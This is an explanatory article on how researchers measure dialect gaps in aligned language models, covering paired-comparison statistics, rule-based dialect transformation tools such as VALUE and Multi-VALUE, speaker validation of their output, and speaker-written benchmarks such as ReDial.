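# Measuring how aligned language models treat dialects: test sets, text transformation tools and probes

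## What a dialect gap is and how paired comparison measures it

Dialect robustness is a language model's ability to do a task equally well, or almost, whether people write to it in a standard variety or in a dialect. Researchers measure it by writing the same content in both varieties, giving the model each version and comparing the results. The dialect gap is the difference in the model's score or behaviour between the two versions. Most of the evidence concerns English, and most of that compares Standard American English (SAE), the variety of US schools and formal writing, with African American English (AAE). AAE has over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Researchers also call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Some call SAE White Mainstream English, to stress whose usage became the standard.

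The result of the subtraction is hard to interpret because rewriting a text from SAE into dialect usually changes it in other ways too. The spelling may become less regular, the tone more casual and the swearing more frequent, and the person or program that rewrote it may have made errors. A model could be reacting to any of these changes.

### Dialects have rules

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) defines a dialect as a variety of a language that has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation but can be understood by speakers of the language's other dialects. Both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE) fit this definition, though some linguists regard SAE as a construct and not a natural variety. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) defines a dialect as a set of correlated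 features that a group of speakers shares, a definition better suited to counting.

Linguists long ago rejected the common view that AAE is SAE with errors in it. In December 1996, a school board in Oakland, California, decided to take its students' AAE into account in teaching them SAE, and the press ridiculed the decision. The following month, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

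The verb *be* follows such rules in AAE. Where SAE has "She is a teacher", AAE allows "She a teacher", an example from Lisa Green's *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*. But AAE speakers keep the verb in the past tense ("I was cool"), after *I* ("I'm all right"), under stress and at the end of a phrase, as Geoffrey Pullum explains in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*. SAE speakers shorten the verb to a single consonant under similar conditions, as in "You're so kind".

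AAE also has a *be* that speakers never drop. It marks habit, so "He be singin'" means that he usually sings, not that he is singing now. Pullum cites a newspaper columnist who mocked the Oakland decision. The columnist invented a taxi driver who asks "What you be talkin' 'bout" when he means right now, but an AAE speaker would say "What you talkin' 'bout". Pullum argues that this is a grammatical mistake in AAE, which is possible only if AAE has a grammar. Anyone who writes test items by adding dialect features to SAE text can make the same kind of mistake.

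Negative concord, in which several negative words agree and express a single negation, is another regular pattern. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* gives the example of AAE "I don't never have no problems" for SAE "I don't ever have any problems". Standard Italian requires negative concord in sentences such as "Non ha telefonato nessuno" (literally "not has telephoned no one"), which means "nobody called".

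Writers sometimes show pronunciation through spelling, as in "dey" for *they* or "iont" for *I don't*. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, combined 59 million geolocated tweets with census data. They found "iont" about 930 times as likely in the language their statistical model tied to African American neighbourhoods as in the rest. They also warn that spelling is an imperfect guide to pronunciation. The same tweets contained many forms like "dnt" and "dwn", which are typing habits with no counterpart in speech. A test set drawn from such tweets therefore mixes dialect with online shorthand.

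Not all African Americans speak AAE, and some people who do are not African American. It varies by region, and most of its features are optional, so a speaker may use one in one sentence and not in the next. Any dialect version of a text is therefore one of many that a speaker might have written, some with far more dialect features than others.

### How developers align a chat model

A chat model starts as a plain language model, trained on an enormous collection of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Dialect is already scarce in such text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined 12 open collections and found that AAE made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automatic filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality text were more likely to keep SAE than AAE.

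Alignment comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies to sample requests. If the requests contain little dialect, the model gets little practice in interpreting instructions written in it, and if the replies are all in SAE, the model learns to answer in SAE.

Developers then collect preference pairs. For one prompt there are two candidate replies, and an annotator marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers can use these pairs in two ways. They can train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, so that chosen replies score higher than rejected ones; reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model towards replies that score well. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen reply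 relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The quantity

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

serves as an implicit reward, where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to reply *y* after prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability under the frozen copy. This is why researchers can test a DPO model for dialect preferences much as they test a reward model.

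Annotators could introduce dialect bias here. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, point out that developers rarely document who annotates, and that people who do not speak AAE often perceive it as obscene or offensive. An annotator who reacts this way may reject a good reply because of its AAE wording. A reward model trained on enough such choices would apply the same preference to every reply it scores, and DPO would train the preference directly into the chat model.

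Dialect is also scarce in preference data. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, ran automatic dialect recognisers over two public preference sets, and the recognisers flagged only 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts. The true shares may be even lower, because these recognisers produce false positives on raw user requests. Anything a model learns at this stage about replying to dialect speakers therefore comes from very few examples or carries over from SAE.

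### Four quantities under one name

Researchers use "dialect bias" for at least four different measurements, and a model can do badly on one of them and well on another.

Task accuracy is the most straightforward measure. Each item has the same correct answer whichever dialect the question is written in, so the gap is the difference in the percentage correct. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), accuracy was lower on the AAE versions of a set of questions than on any other rewrite that kept the meaning.

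A model's judgements of a writer can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, laziness and rudeness. If two tweets have the same content but one is rated less intelligent, the model has penalised its form. Researchers call the bias covert when dialect alone triggers it and overt when the prompt names the dialect or the group.

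A dialect gap in reward scores, which users never see, can mean either of two things, and Mire and colleagues measured both. The first is that a reward model gives a dialect text a lower score than its SAE counterpart. The second is that the model ranks the rejected reply above the chosen one more often when the prompt and both candidate replies are in dialect than when they are in SAE. A reward model that took exactly one point off every dialect text would show only the first gap.

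A model's reply to dialect speakers can be worse or just differently worded, and the two need separate treatment. If a shopping assistant leaves out information for dialect speakers that it gives to others, the reply is worse, and Harvey and colleagues call the result a quality-of-service harm. If it answers an AAE question in SAE, the difference is one of style, which users may or may not mind. AAE-speaking evaluators in a study by Finch and colleagues rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026). Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of a variety to decide whether a model should reply in it.

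### The paired design

Paired comparison gives a model two texts meant to say the same thing in different varieties, so that topic and difficulty stay the same. Without pairing, a difference in how the model treats messages from AAE speakers and from everyone else could arise because the two groups ask about different things, or because some questions are harder than others. In one pair from Kou and colleagues, a user asks for tips on cheap theatre tickets, and the AAE version differs from the SAE version only in using *keep* for *keeps*, *been* for *has been*, and *y'all* for *you*. In other studies, the dialect version comes from a speaker, a language model or a program that applies documented grammatical rules.

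Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. It gets 80 right in SAE and 76 right in dialect.

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in SAE | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong in SAE | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The net gap is 4 points, but the model's success depended on the variety for 16 items, with 10 flipping from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Most of this instability is not visible in the totals, and a user whose answer becomes wrong is not helped by another user's answer becoming right.

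McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the flips. The 70 items that the model got right both times and the 14 it got wrong both times carry no information about which variety it handles better. If neither variety had an advantage, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* flips to wrong and *c* flips to right, the statistic is

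χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 6)² / 16 = 1,

well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation leads to the same verdict: 16 fair coin tosses split 10–6 or more unevenly about 45% of the time. It would take 13 flips against 3 to pass.

The test was too small to show that the model is robust, since an approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 points in favour of dialect to 12 points against it. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, 100 flips would go against dialect and 60 in its favour, χ² would be 10, and the same 4-point gap would be significant. Mire and colleagues, with 1,843 items per reward model, could detect drops of that size. In the wider field, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

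*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six models gave 15% to 53% of tweets a different sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) in AAE than in SAE translation. Some of those flips could come from translations that changed the meaning. To check, the researchers had the same translator turn the SAE versions back into AAE, and kept only the tweets whose back-translation got the same label as the original and sounded natural to native speakers. For Gemma-3, one of the six models, the share of flips fell from 15% to 13%. Unstable translation thus seems to explain little of that model's gap, although the check would miss a change of tone that the translator introduced in the SAE version and reversed in the back-translation.

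Ratings and reward scores come as numbers, and for these researchers often report Cohen's d. For paired scores it is

d = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences,

where each difference is the SAE score minus the dialect score for one pair. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Say a model rates ten pairs for how articulate they are, gives the SAE version one point more in four of them and ties the other six. The mean difference is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.52, and d is about 0.77.

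The value of d depends on how consistent the differences are as well as how large they are. A tiny difference that recurs in nearly every pair gives a large d because its standard deviation is small. Differences in opposite directions also cancel out. If the SAE version scores two points higher in five pairs and two points lower in the other five, d is zero even though the rating changed in every pair. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, which would be 2 in this case.

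A statistically significant gap can still be small, because the usual t statistic for paired scores equals d multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. With the 2,019 pairs of tweets in their dataset, a d of just 0.05 would count as significant.

### Construct validity and ecological validity

No statistical test can show that a gap is due to dialect. That is a question of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. In the 2,019 tweet pairs, for example, crowdworkers wrote the SAE versions of AAE tweets. They were told to fix punctuation, spell out acronyms, remove emoticons and leave most swear words alone. Yet Harvey and colleagues searched the pairs for common swear words and found more of them in the AAE version over 10% of the time. A model that rates the AAE tweets as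 ruder may be responding to the swearing rather than the dialect.

Ecological validity is the resemblance of a test to real use. Bean and colleagues treat it as one aspect of construct validity, but in dialect research it helps to separate the two because improving one often weakens the other. Removing a single *is* from a maths problem isolates one grammatical feature almost perfectly, but hardly anyone would type the result. People really wrote the tweets, but they were addressing friends and followers rather than asking a chatbot for help.

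## Rule-based tools that rewrite standard English into dialect

A rule-based transformation program takes a text in Standard American English, finds places where a documented dialect feature could occur, and rewrites them to include it. The method is cheap and gives researchers a lot of control. They can convert an existing test with thousands of items, keep its answer key, and switch single features on or off to see which ones cause errors. But the program produces the dialect as its rules describe it, and speakers have often disagreed with the result.

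### VALUE: eleven rules and a word list

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) converts most of the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, into AAE. Its program first parses each sentence, labeling every word's part of speech and identifying which words depend on which. Each of its 11 grammatical rules applies only when the parse meets certain conditions. The rule for negative concord needs a negated verb with an indefinite noun as its object, so it can help turn "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but it doesn't apply to "He doesn't have the camera". Other rules drop *is* and *are*, remove the possessive ending ("Rolanda bed"), or turn "There is some milk in the fridge" into "It's some milk in the fridge".

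Grammatical rules leave vocabulary alone, and the team knew of no comprehensive AAE dictionary. They built a word list from the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected. A word embedding model, trained on those tweets, represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For a set *S* of known SAE–AAE word pairs, the team averaged the differences between the two vectors:

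c = (1 / |S|) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

The result, *c*, is the direction from one variety to the other. They ranked new word pairs by how closely the difference between the two words' vectors matched that direction. Automatic filtering left 2,460 pairs. They then removed by hand the pairs whose words differ in meaning, such as *mom* and *gramps*. The program replaces any SAE word on the final list of 1,988 pairs with one of its AAE variants, chosen at random.

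This list comes from tweets, so it mixes dialect with online shorthand. *Beefing* for *arguing* is dialect vocabulary, and *sista* for *sister* reflects pronunciation, but people type *prob* for *probably* in any dialect. Another variant for *probably* is *def*, which usually means "definitely", and the variants for *dude* include forms of the n-word. A gap on the full version of VALUE could therefore come from a changed meaning or from what looks like a slur. A second version uses only the grammatical rules, which avoids these problems.

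The answer key stays valid only if the rewriting preserves meaning. That is reasonable to assume for most of the tasks, since dropping *is* from a film review doesn't change its sentiment. The assumption fails for CoLA, a GLUE task in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Many of its sentences are deliberately ungrammatical, and the team couldn't say how a speaker should translate ungrammatical SAE into ungrammatical AAE. Double negatives can also be ambiguous. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which tests language models on transformed questions, points out that readers may interpret two negatives literally or as a single negation, and that people who don't know the dialect may struggle as much as models do.

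In 2022, the alternative to rules was a neural network that learns to imitate a style. Ziems and colleagues tried one called STRAP and found that its output was much more varied than their rules' output. But STRAP also added and omitted details, and a missing detail can change the right answer in a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### eWAVE and Multi-VALUE

Multi-VALUE extends the method from one dialect to 50. Its rules come from the electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database of which grammatical features occur in which Englishes. The editors of eWAVE designed a questionnaire on 235 features with help from experts on different types of variety, then sent it to informants. The informants based their answers on published descriptions, natural language samples and native speakers' knowledge. Kortmann and Lunkenheimer make clear in *The Mouton World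 Atlas of Variation in English* that the answers describe spontaneous speech, so using them for written test questions already goes beyond what they describe.

The second edition of the eWAVE atlas covered 50 varieties of English and 26 pidgins and creoles, according to LINGUIST List's *The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English eWAVE 2.0 Released*. For the third edition, *eWAVE 3.0*, Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret added a 77th variety and revised some ratings after surveying the atlas's 84 contributors. The ratings for Kenyan English changed substantially, so a program that follows the atlas would now write Kenyan English differently.

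Ziems and colleagues turned 189 of the 235 features into rules for Multi-VALUE. They left out creoles, which speakers of other Englishes can't easily understand, and implemented at least 80% of the features the atlas lists for each of the 50 remaining varieties. Some features depend on information that an SAE sentence may not contain. For instance, a program can't choose between separate pronouns for two, three and four people if the sentence doesn't include the number.

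The "give passive" of Colloquial Singapore English shows how a rule works. Suppose the program receives "John was scolded by his boss".

1. It parses the sentence and looks for a passive construction with three parts: a main verb in the past participle (*scolded*), a passive subject (*John*) and an agent (*his boss*). "John was scolded" has no agent, so the rule would not apply to it.
2. It keeps the passive subject, *John*, at the front.
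3. It inserts the verb *give*.
4. It adds the agent, *his boss*, without the word *by*.
5. It adds the main verb in its base form, *scold*.

The result is "John give his boss scold". If the sentence belonged to a test item, the item would keep its original answer.

The program applies each rule with a probability that depends on how common the feature is in the dialect, according to the atlas. The probability is 100% for features listed as pervasive or obligatory, 60% for those that are neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for rare ones, and 0% where the feature is absent or the atlas has no information. The program therefore applies the give passive at every opportunity in Colloquial Singapore English, at 30% of opportunities in Philippine English, and never in Indian English.

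These percentages are rules of thumb, not measured frequencies. The figure for the top category is the most doubtful, because a feature can be pervasive in a community without being obligatory. If a program applies the pervasive features of AAE every time, its output doesn't reflect speakers' option to leave them out.

VALUE's 11 rules and Multi-VALUE's feature list both leave out the habitual *be* of "He be singin'", a serious omission because it is among the best-known features of AAE. A test built with these rules can't show whether a model understands habitual *be*.

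### Adding pronunciation through spelling

Multi-VALUE changes grammar and mostly leaves spelling alone. In *PhonATe*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues presented a tool that respells words to reflect AAE pronunciation. They say earlier work had overlooked this kind of feature, although VALUE's word list contains some respellings.

There is good evidence that people type such forms. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 respellings from earlier studies of AAE on Twitter, such as *brotha* for *brother*. In their data, 30 of the 31 were at least as common in the language associated with African American neighbourhoods as in the rest, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. *Talmbout* ("talking about") was about 810 times as common.

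Respelling makes a test more like real messages but also makes the result harder to interpret. A model that fails on *talmbout* may have trouble with AAE, or with any spelling it has rarely seen. This matters for reward models in particular, because Mire and colleagues used these tools to translate RewardBench, a standard test of such models, into AAE.

### What speakers accepted

For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues worked with DataWorks, a Georgia Tech programme that involves members of under-represented communities in data work. Three AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. They saw only the effects of the grammatical rules, so they did not judge the word list.

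| Rule | Accepted by at least two of three | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Drop possessive ending | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| Drop verb endings | 97.1% | 82.3% |
| Drop *is*, *are* and other auxiliaries | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Negative concord | 95.9% | 73.6% |
| Drop *who* or *that* in relative clauses | 94.1% | 58.3% |
| *It* or *dey* for *there* | 91.4% | 57.9% |

The speakers often disagreed with each other, even though the majority figures look excellent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.26.

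One reason, according to discussions with the speakers, was that their judgements differed less over grammar than over what sounds awkward in a given setting. They helped design a separate ten-point scale for this, from "not very cool" to "cool", to rate how a sentence would be received in their community. They also disliked some spellings that the team had taken from the linguistics literature, especially *dey* for *there are*, where some preferred *dey're*.

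Multi-VALUE had a much larger validation. Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened them with a quiz on the grammar of the dialect they said they spoke. Three annotators judged each of about 19,000 sentence pairs and marked any change that was ungrammatical in their own dialect. The team reported accuracy for the 92 rules with at least five different sentences. By majority vote, 74 of these rules were more than 95% accurate, including 55 with no errors, and the least accurate scored 81.8%.

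That leaves 97 of the 189 rules without a score, including the give passive and the three rules that drop *is* or *are* before a noun ("He a good teacher"), an adjective ("She smart") or a place ("She at home"). For AAE, the earlier validation partly fills this gap, since VALUE's rule for auxiliaries also covers dropped *is* and *are*.

The annotators were also unevenly spread across dialects, with 29 for Chicano English, 13 for Colloquial American English and 11 for Indian English, but only one for urban AAE, so a majority vote among urban AAE speakers was impossible. Many AAE rules have good scores because speakers of other dialects accepted the same feature in their own. Chicano English speakers can confirm that "I don't want no help" is grammatical for them, but not that the program uses negative concord where an AAE speaker would.

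### How good rules make bad sentences

Users of Multi-VALUE get whole sentences, which did much worse than the single rules. Ziems and colleagues ran the program on 7,983 questions from CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. It changed 1,726 questions for Chicano English and 6,825 for Indian English. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the changed questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English. The team attributes the lower figure to the larger number of features in Indian English.

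Rules that are each fairly accurate can still produce many bad sentences when applied together. If every rule is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the sentence, then applying eight rules gives a good sentence with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

| Rules applied | Each rule 95% accurate | Each rule 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
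| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 66% | 92% |

This is an illustration, and its match with the Indian English figure is a coincidence. CoQA questions are short, so eight changes in one question would be a lot, and most of the validated rules scored well above 95%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because one parsing mistake can cause several rules to fail.

Rules that work alone can also clash when combined. A screenshot of the annotation task shows "What was it called?" turned into "What-all have been it called?" *What-all* is a real dialect form, but the full sentence is garbled. The scores for single rules may also be too generous, because a majority vote among three annotators hides one annotator's objection.

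Multi-VALUE gives no comparable figure for AAE, but the VALUE data give a rough idea. AAE speakers built a checked test set from the program's output by either confirming each sentence as natural or writing their own version. Their own versions make up between 19% and 48% of the items, depending on the task, which is far more than the rules' majority scores of above 90% would suggest.

In a large test, it is easy to miss places where a tool applies a rule too widely. VALUE's possessive rule should not turn *Reese's Pieces* into *Reese Pieces*, but nothing in the phrase's grammar shows that it is a brand name. Idioms cause the same problem. If a model gives a wrong answer because of this, the test counts the tool's error as a dialect gap.

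### The original stress tests

The first results obtained with these programs are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These were not chat models, and researchers had to train them separately for each task.

Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SAE and tested it on both varieties. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | SAE | AAE grammar only | AAE grammar and vocabulary | Checked by speakers |
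|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? (MNLI) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |

The gaps are small, and there is none on RTE, which has the least training data of the four tasks. Grammar alone accounts for more than half of the drop on each of the other three, so the doubtful entries in the word list can't explain all of it. The last column is harder to use because the speaker-checked sets contain only some of the items, and the team gave no SAE scores for those items alone.

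The team also counted how often each rule turned a right answer on MNLI into a wrong one. Negative concord did so in 6.9% of cases, vocabulary changes in 5.9%, and dropped auxiliaries in 4.2%. The highest rate, 9.1% for negative inversion ("Don't no suffering last forever"), comes from a single error in 11 cases. With negative concord, the model most often mislabeled neutral pairs as contradictions, perhaps because it treated extra negative words as a sign of disagreement. These rates leave out answers that changed from wrong to right, so they don't measure the net change in accuracy. Some right answers would also become wrong after any rewording, whether or not it involved dialect.

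With Multi-VALUE, the gaps were much larger for some varieties, as the next table shows with figures from Ziems and colleagues. The first two rows give F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The third gives the percentage of database queries that exactly matched the correct query. The last gives BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

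| Task and model | SAE | Chicano | Appalachian | Urban AAE | Indian | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, BERT | 77.2 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| Questions about a passage, RoBERTa | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Turning questions into database queries, T5-3B | 71.7 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
| Translation into German, NLLB 1.3B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 25.3 |

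In the first three rows, the program rewrote only the questions, not the passages or databases. This is realistic, since a dialect speaker who looks something up will usually find it written in a standard variety. But it also means that models may fail because the question and passage are in different dialects. This mismatch is probably not the only cause, because the gaps were about as large on the database task, where the tables and queries have no dialect.

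Training on transformed text closed much of the gap. RoBERTa's score on Singapore English rose from 68.8 to 78.5 after training on a mixture of all the features, while its SAE score fell by 1.2 points. The gap therefore existed partly because the model had not seen such sentences before. Some of the gain may also come from the model learning patterns specific to the program that transformed the text.

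In an early test of a chat model, Liu, Held and Yang (2023), in *DADA*, gave ChatGPT 500 AAE examples from each of seven VALUE test sets. Its average score was 68, but without SAE results for the same examples, readers can't tell how much of the shortfall was due to dialect. When the researchers told ChatGPT that it was a native speaker of the dialect, the average fell to 59.

### Synthetic text against corrected text

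Ziems and colleagues compared synthetic versions of CoQA in Chicano and Indian English with speaker-approved versions, in which annotators had reworded or removed the faulty questions. The two versions gave almost identical scores for Chicano English, but the synthetic version overstated the gap with standard English for Indian English.

| Model | Indian English gap, program's text | Indian English gap, corrected text |
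|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.4 points | 4.9 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.7 points | 4.1 points |

Roughly a quarter of the measured gap disappeared once speakers had corrected the questions. The team attributes this to the program using more dialect features than some annotators naturally would. Ungrammatical output could also explain it, since speakers had rejected a third of the questions it changed.

The remaining gap is good evidence that the models had trouble with features of Indian English that speakers accept. But the corrected questions are not an independent sample of the dialect, because annotators started from the program's sentences and corrected only what was wrong, so the two versions share most of their wording. The near-perfect match for Chicano English is even less informative, because nearly four out of five questions were still in their original SAE form.

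### DIA-HARM, a recent use

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) applied Multi-VALUE to nine collections of true and false claims, covering politics, health and social media rumours. They tested 16 disinformation detectors on the resulting set of about 195,000 texts in 50 dialects. For nearly all detectors trained for the task, F1 on human-written texts fell by 1.4% to 3.6% when the text changed from SAE to dialect. F1 combines how many false claims a detector catches with how often the claims it flags are in fact false. On AI-generated texts, performance stayed stable or improved.

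General language models without special training did worse, with drops of up to 27%. Some of them were too weak for the comparison to mean much. Llama-3.2-1B dropped by only 1.9%, but its F1 on dialect texts was just 0.2%, so the small drop doesn't show that it is robust to dialect.

Several of the team's sample transformations are questionable. The program turned "will join forces" into "finna join forces", but *finna* refers to the immediate future, while *will* can also refer to later events. It also turned "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which changes one democracy into several. Such changes could affect the right answer in a test of whether claims are true.

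The texts scored well for preserving meaning on most automatic checks, but poorly on the one check designed for dialect. That check used a language model to pick out dialect features and looked them up in the eWAVE atlas to see whether they belonged to the target dialect. The average score was 0.20 for human-written texts and 0.10 for AI-generated ones, which is very low for a program whose rules come from the same atlas. Either the program produces many features that don't fit the target dialect, or the language model is poor at recognising dialect features. The scores alone don't show which.

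Lucas and colleagues regard the gaps they measured as a minimum. They argue that detectors that fail on grammatical changes alone will do worse on real dialect, which also differs in vocabulary and style. Ziems and colleagues, writing about Multi-VALUE's output, concluded instead that models should do at least as well on a real dialect as on the synthetic one, because speakers use the dialect's features less densely. Both effects are plausible, and they work against each other. The Indian English comparison supports the second view, but only for text that began as the program's output. Nobody can yet check which view holds for disinformation, because no collection of false claims written by dialect speakers exists.

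### Too few features or too many

Comparisons between dialects are even less reliable than comparisons with SAE, because the program changes the text far more for some dialects than for others. According to Harvey and colleagues, eWAVE lists 32 features of Chicano English that are at least rare, only one of them pervasive, and 76 of Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive. When they used Multi-VALUE to prepare questions for an audit of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, many of the Chicano English questions were identical to the SAE ones. Some of the Appalachian questions had so many changes that they no longer seemed to mean the same thing.

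They kept the unchanged questions because they considered them valid Chicano English, and reran the program on the overloaded ones. The rules apply at random, so a new run gives a different text. Both decisions are reasonable, but keeping unchanged questions pulls the average gap towards zero, and replacing overloaded ones removes items that a model might well have got wrong.

Unchanged items can have a large effect on the measured gap. On the synthetic CoQA questions, BERT's gap was 0.6 points for Chicano English and 6.4 for Indian English, more than ten times as large. But the program had changed only 21.6% of the Chicano English questions, against 85.4% of the Indian English ones. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing, the gap on the changed questions was about 2.8 points for Chicano English and 7.5 for Indian English, less than three times as large. These figures are approximate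 because an error on one CoQA question can lead to errors on later ones, but much of the apparent difference between the two dialects reflects how often the program changed a question.

The number of features Multi-VALUE has for each dialect may also explain why the quality filter in DIA-HARM accepted more than 99% of texts in Hong Kong and Indian English but only 71% in Chicano English. Lucas and colleagues suspect instead that automatic measures trained on SAE wrongly score subtle dialect differences as errors. But four of the five dialects with the lowest pass rates have fewer than 50 features in Multi-VALUE, while all five with the highest have more than 65. The filter includes a measure of how much the surface of the text has changed, so it may have rejected texts that Multi-VALUE barely altered.

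Within a dialect, some rules also apply far more often than others. Liu and colleagues applied ten AAE rules one at a time to the training examples of MNLI. The word list changed 331,784 examples and the rule for verb endings changed 124,447, but the rule for negative inversion changed only 658. A model could misclassify every example with negative inversion and still have nearly the same average score.

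This is also why the program's probabilities don't control feature density, as Liu and colleagues point out. A probability of 60% means that a rule fires in 60% of the places where it could. The number of dialect features in the resulting text depends just as much on how many such places it contains. At the same settings, short exam questions and chatty messages would have very different densities.

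*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports that, in a program that borrows Multi-VALUE's probability levels, the register (level of formality) of the source text strongly affected how often rules could apply. Raising every probability to 100% did not make the output as dialectal as real dialect text, because the program was limited by the number of different features it covered. A program can therefore overuse the features it has and still produce text with too few kinds of dialect feature.

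### Missing words and missing settings

The most obvious gap in Multi-VALUE is vocabulary, which Ziems and colleagues left out because no general rules describe it and many dialects lack the large text collections needed to learn it. The output therefore combines SAE vocabulary with dialect grammar, which helps isolate grammatical features but makes the text less like what real users write.

The programs also have no information about who is writing to whom. Speakers use more dialect features with some people and in some situations than in others, so Ziems and colleagues warn that the density of dialect features in VALUE may look exaggerated. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* acknowledges making a related assumption in its own questions, that speakers would keep their grammar unchanged when writing questions that test knowledge and reasoning. They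 might drop some features when they write, keep others, and make different typing errors.

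## Benchmarks of parallel questions written by speakers or by language models

Instead of programming rules, researchers can ask speakers or a language model to rewrite a test in dialect. Speakers and models can change vocabulary and phrasing as well as grammar, so the text can look more like something a person would type. But researchers have less control over what changes. A rule that drops *is* changes nothing else, while a rewritten maths problem may also be longer, explain part of the problem or leave out a condition, any of which could change how hard it is.

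### ReDial: AAE speakers rewrite reasoning questions

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 questions from seven existing tests, rewritten by 13 hired AAE speakers. The questions cover Python coding, logic, maths word problems and planning. In a planning question, the model might have to find the shortest possible total time for a first fishing trip, given the steps, how long each takes and which steps must come before others.

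The speakers had to keep numbers, units, names and code unchanged, but could add fillers to sound natural. One speaker wrote each version and a second checked that it sounded natural. People who didn't speak AAE then checked that the essential information was still there. Finally, GPT-4o judged three times whether the AAE version was a valid paraphrase, and the researchers rechecked any item it rejected all three times. They sent faulty versions back to the speakers.

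Lin and colleagues saw no firm boundary around the dialect, so they accepted anyone who identified as a proficient speaker. The writers were otherwise a narrow group. Of the 11 who gave details, nine were men, all were between 23 and 35, and all had degrees.

In tests from September to December 2024, accuracy averaged over 13 models fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. The next table gives the accuracy of four of the stronger models, first with a prompt containing only the question and then with one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The team didn't use the second prompt with o1-preview, which reasons this way by default.

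| Model, late 2024 | SAE, plain prompt | AAE, plain prompt | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 75.9 | 71.1 |

GPT-4o's gap of 11.6 points with the plain prompt came mostly from one task. Its score on the 240 planning questions fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which accounts for about four fifths of the extra errors. The gap on all other questions was about 3 points. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the planning gap shrank to 10 points. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how often GPT-4o worked through the steps before answering, rather than whether it understood the question.

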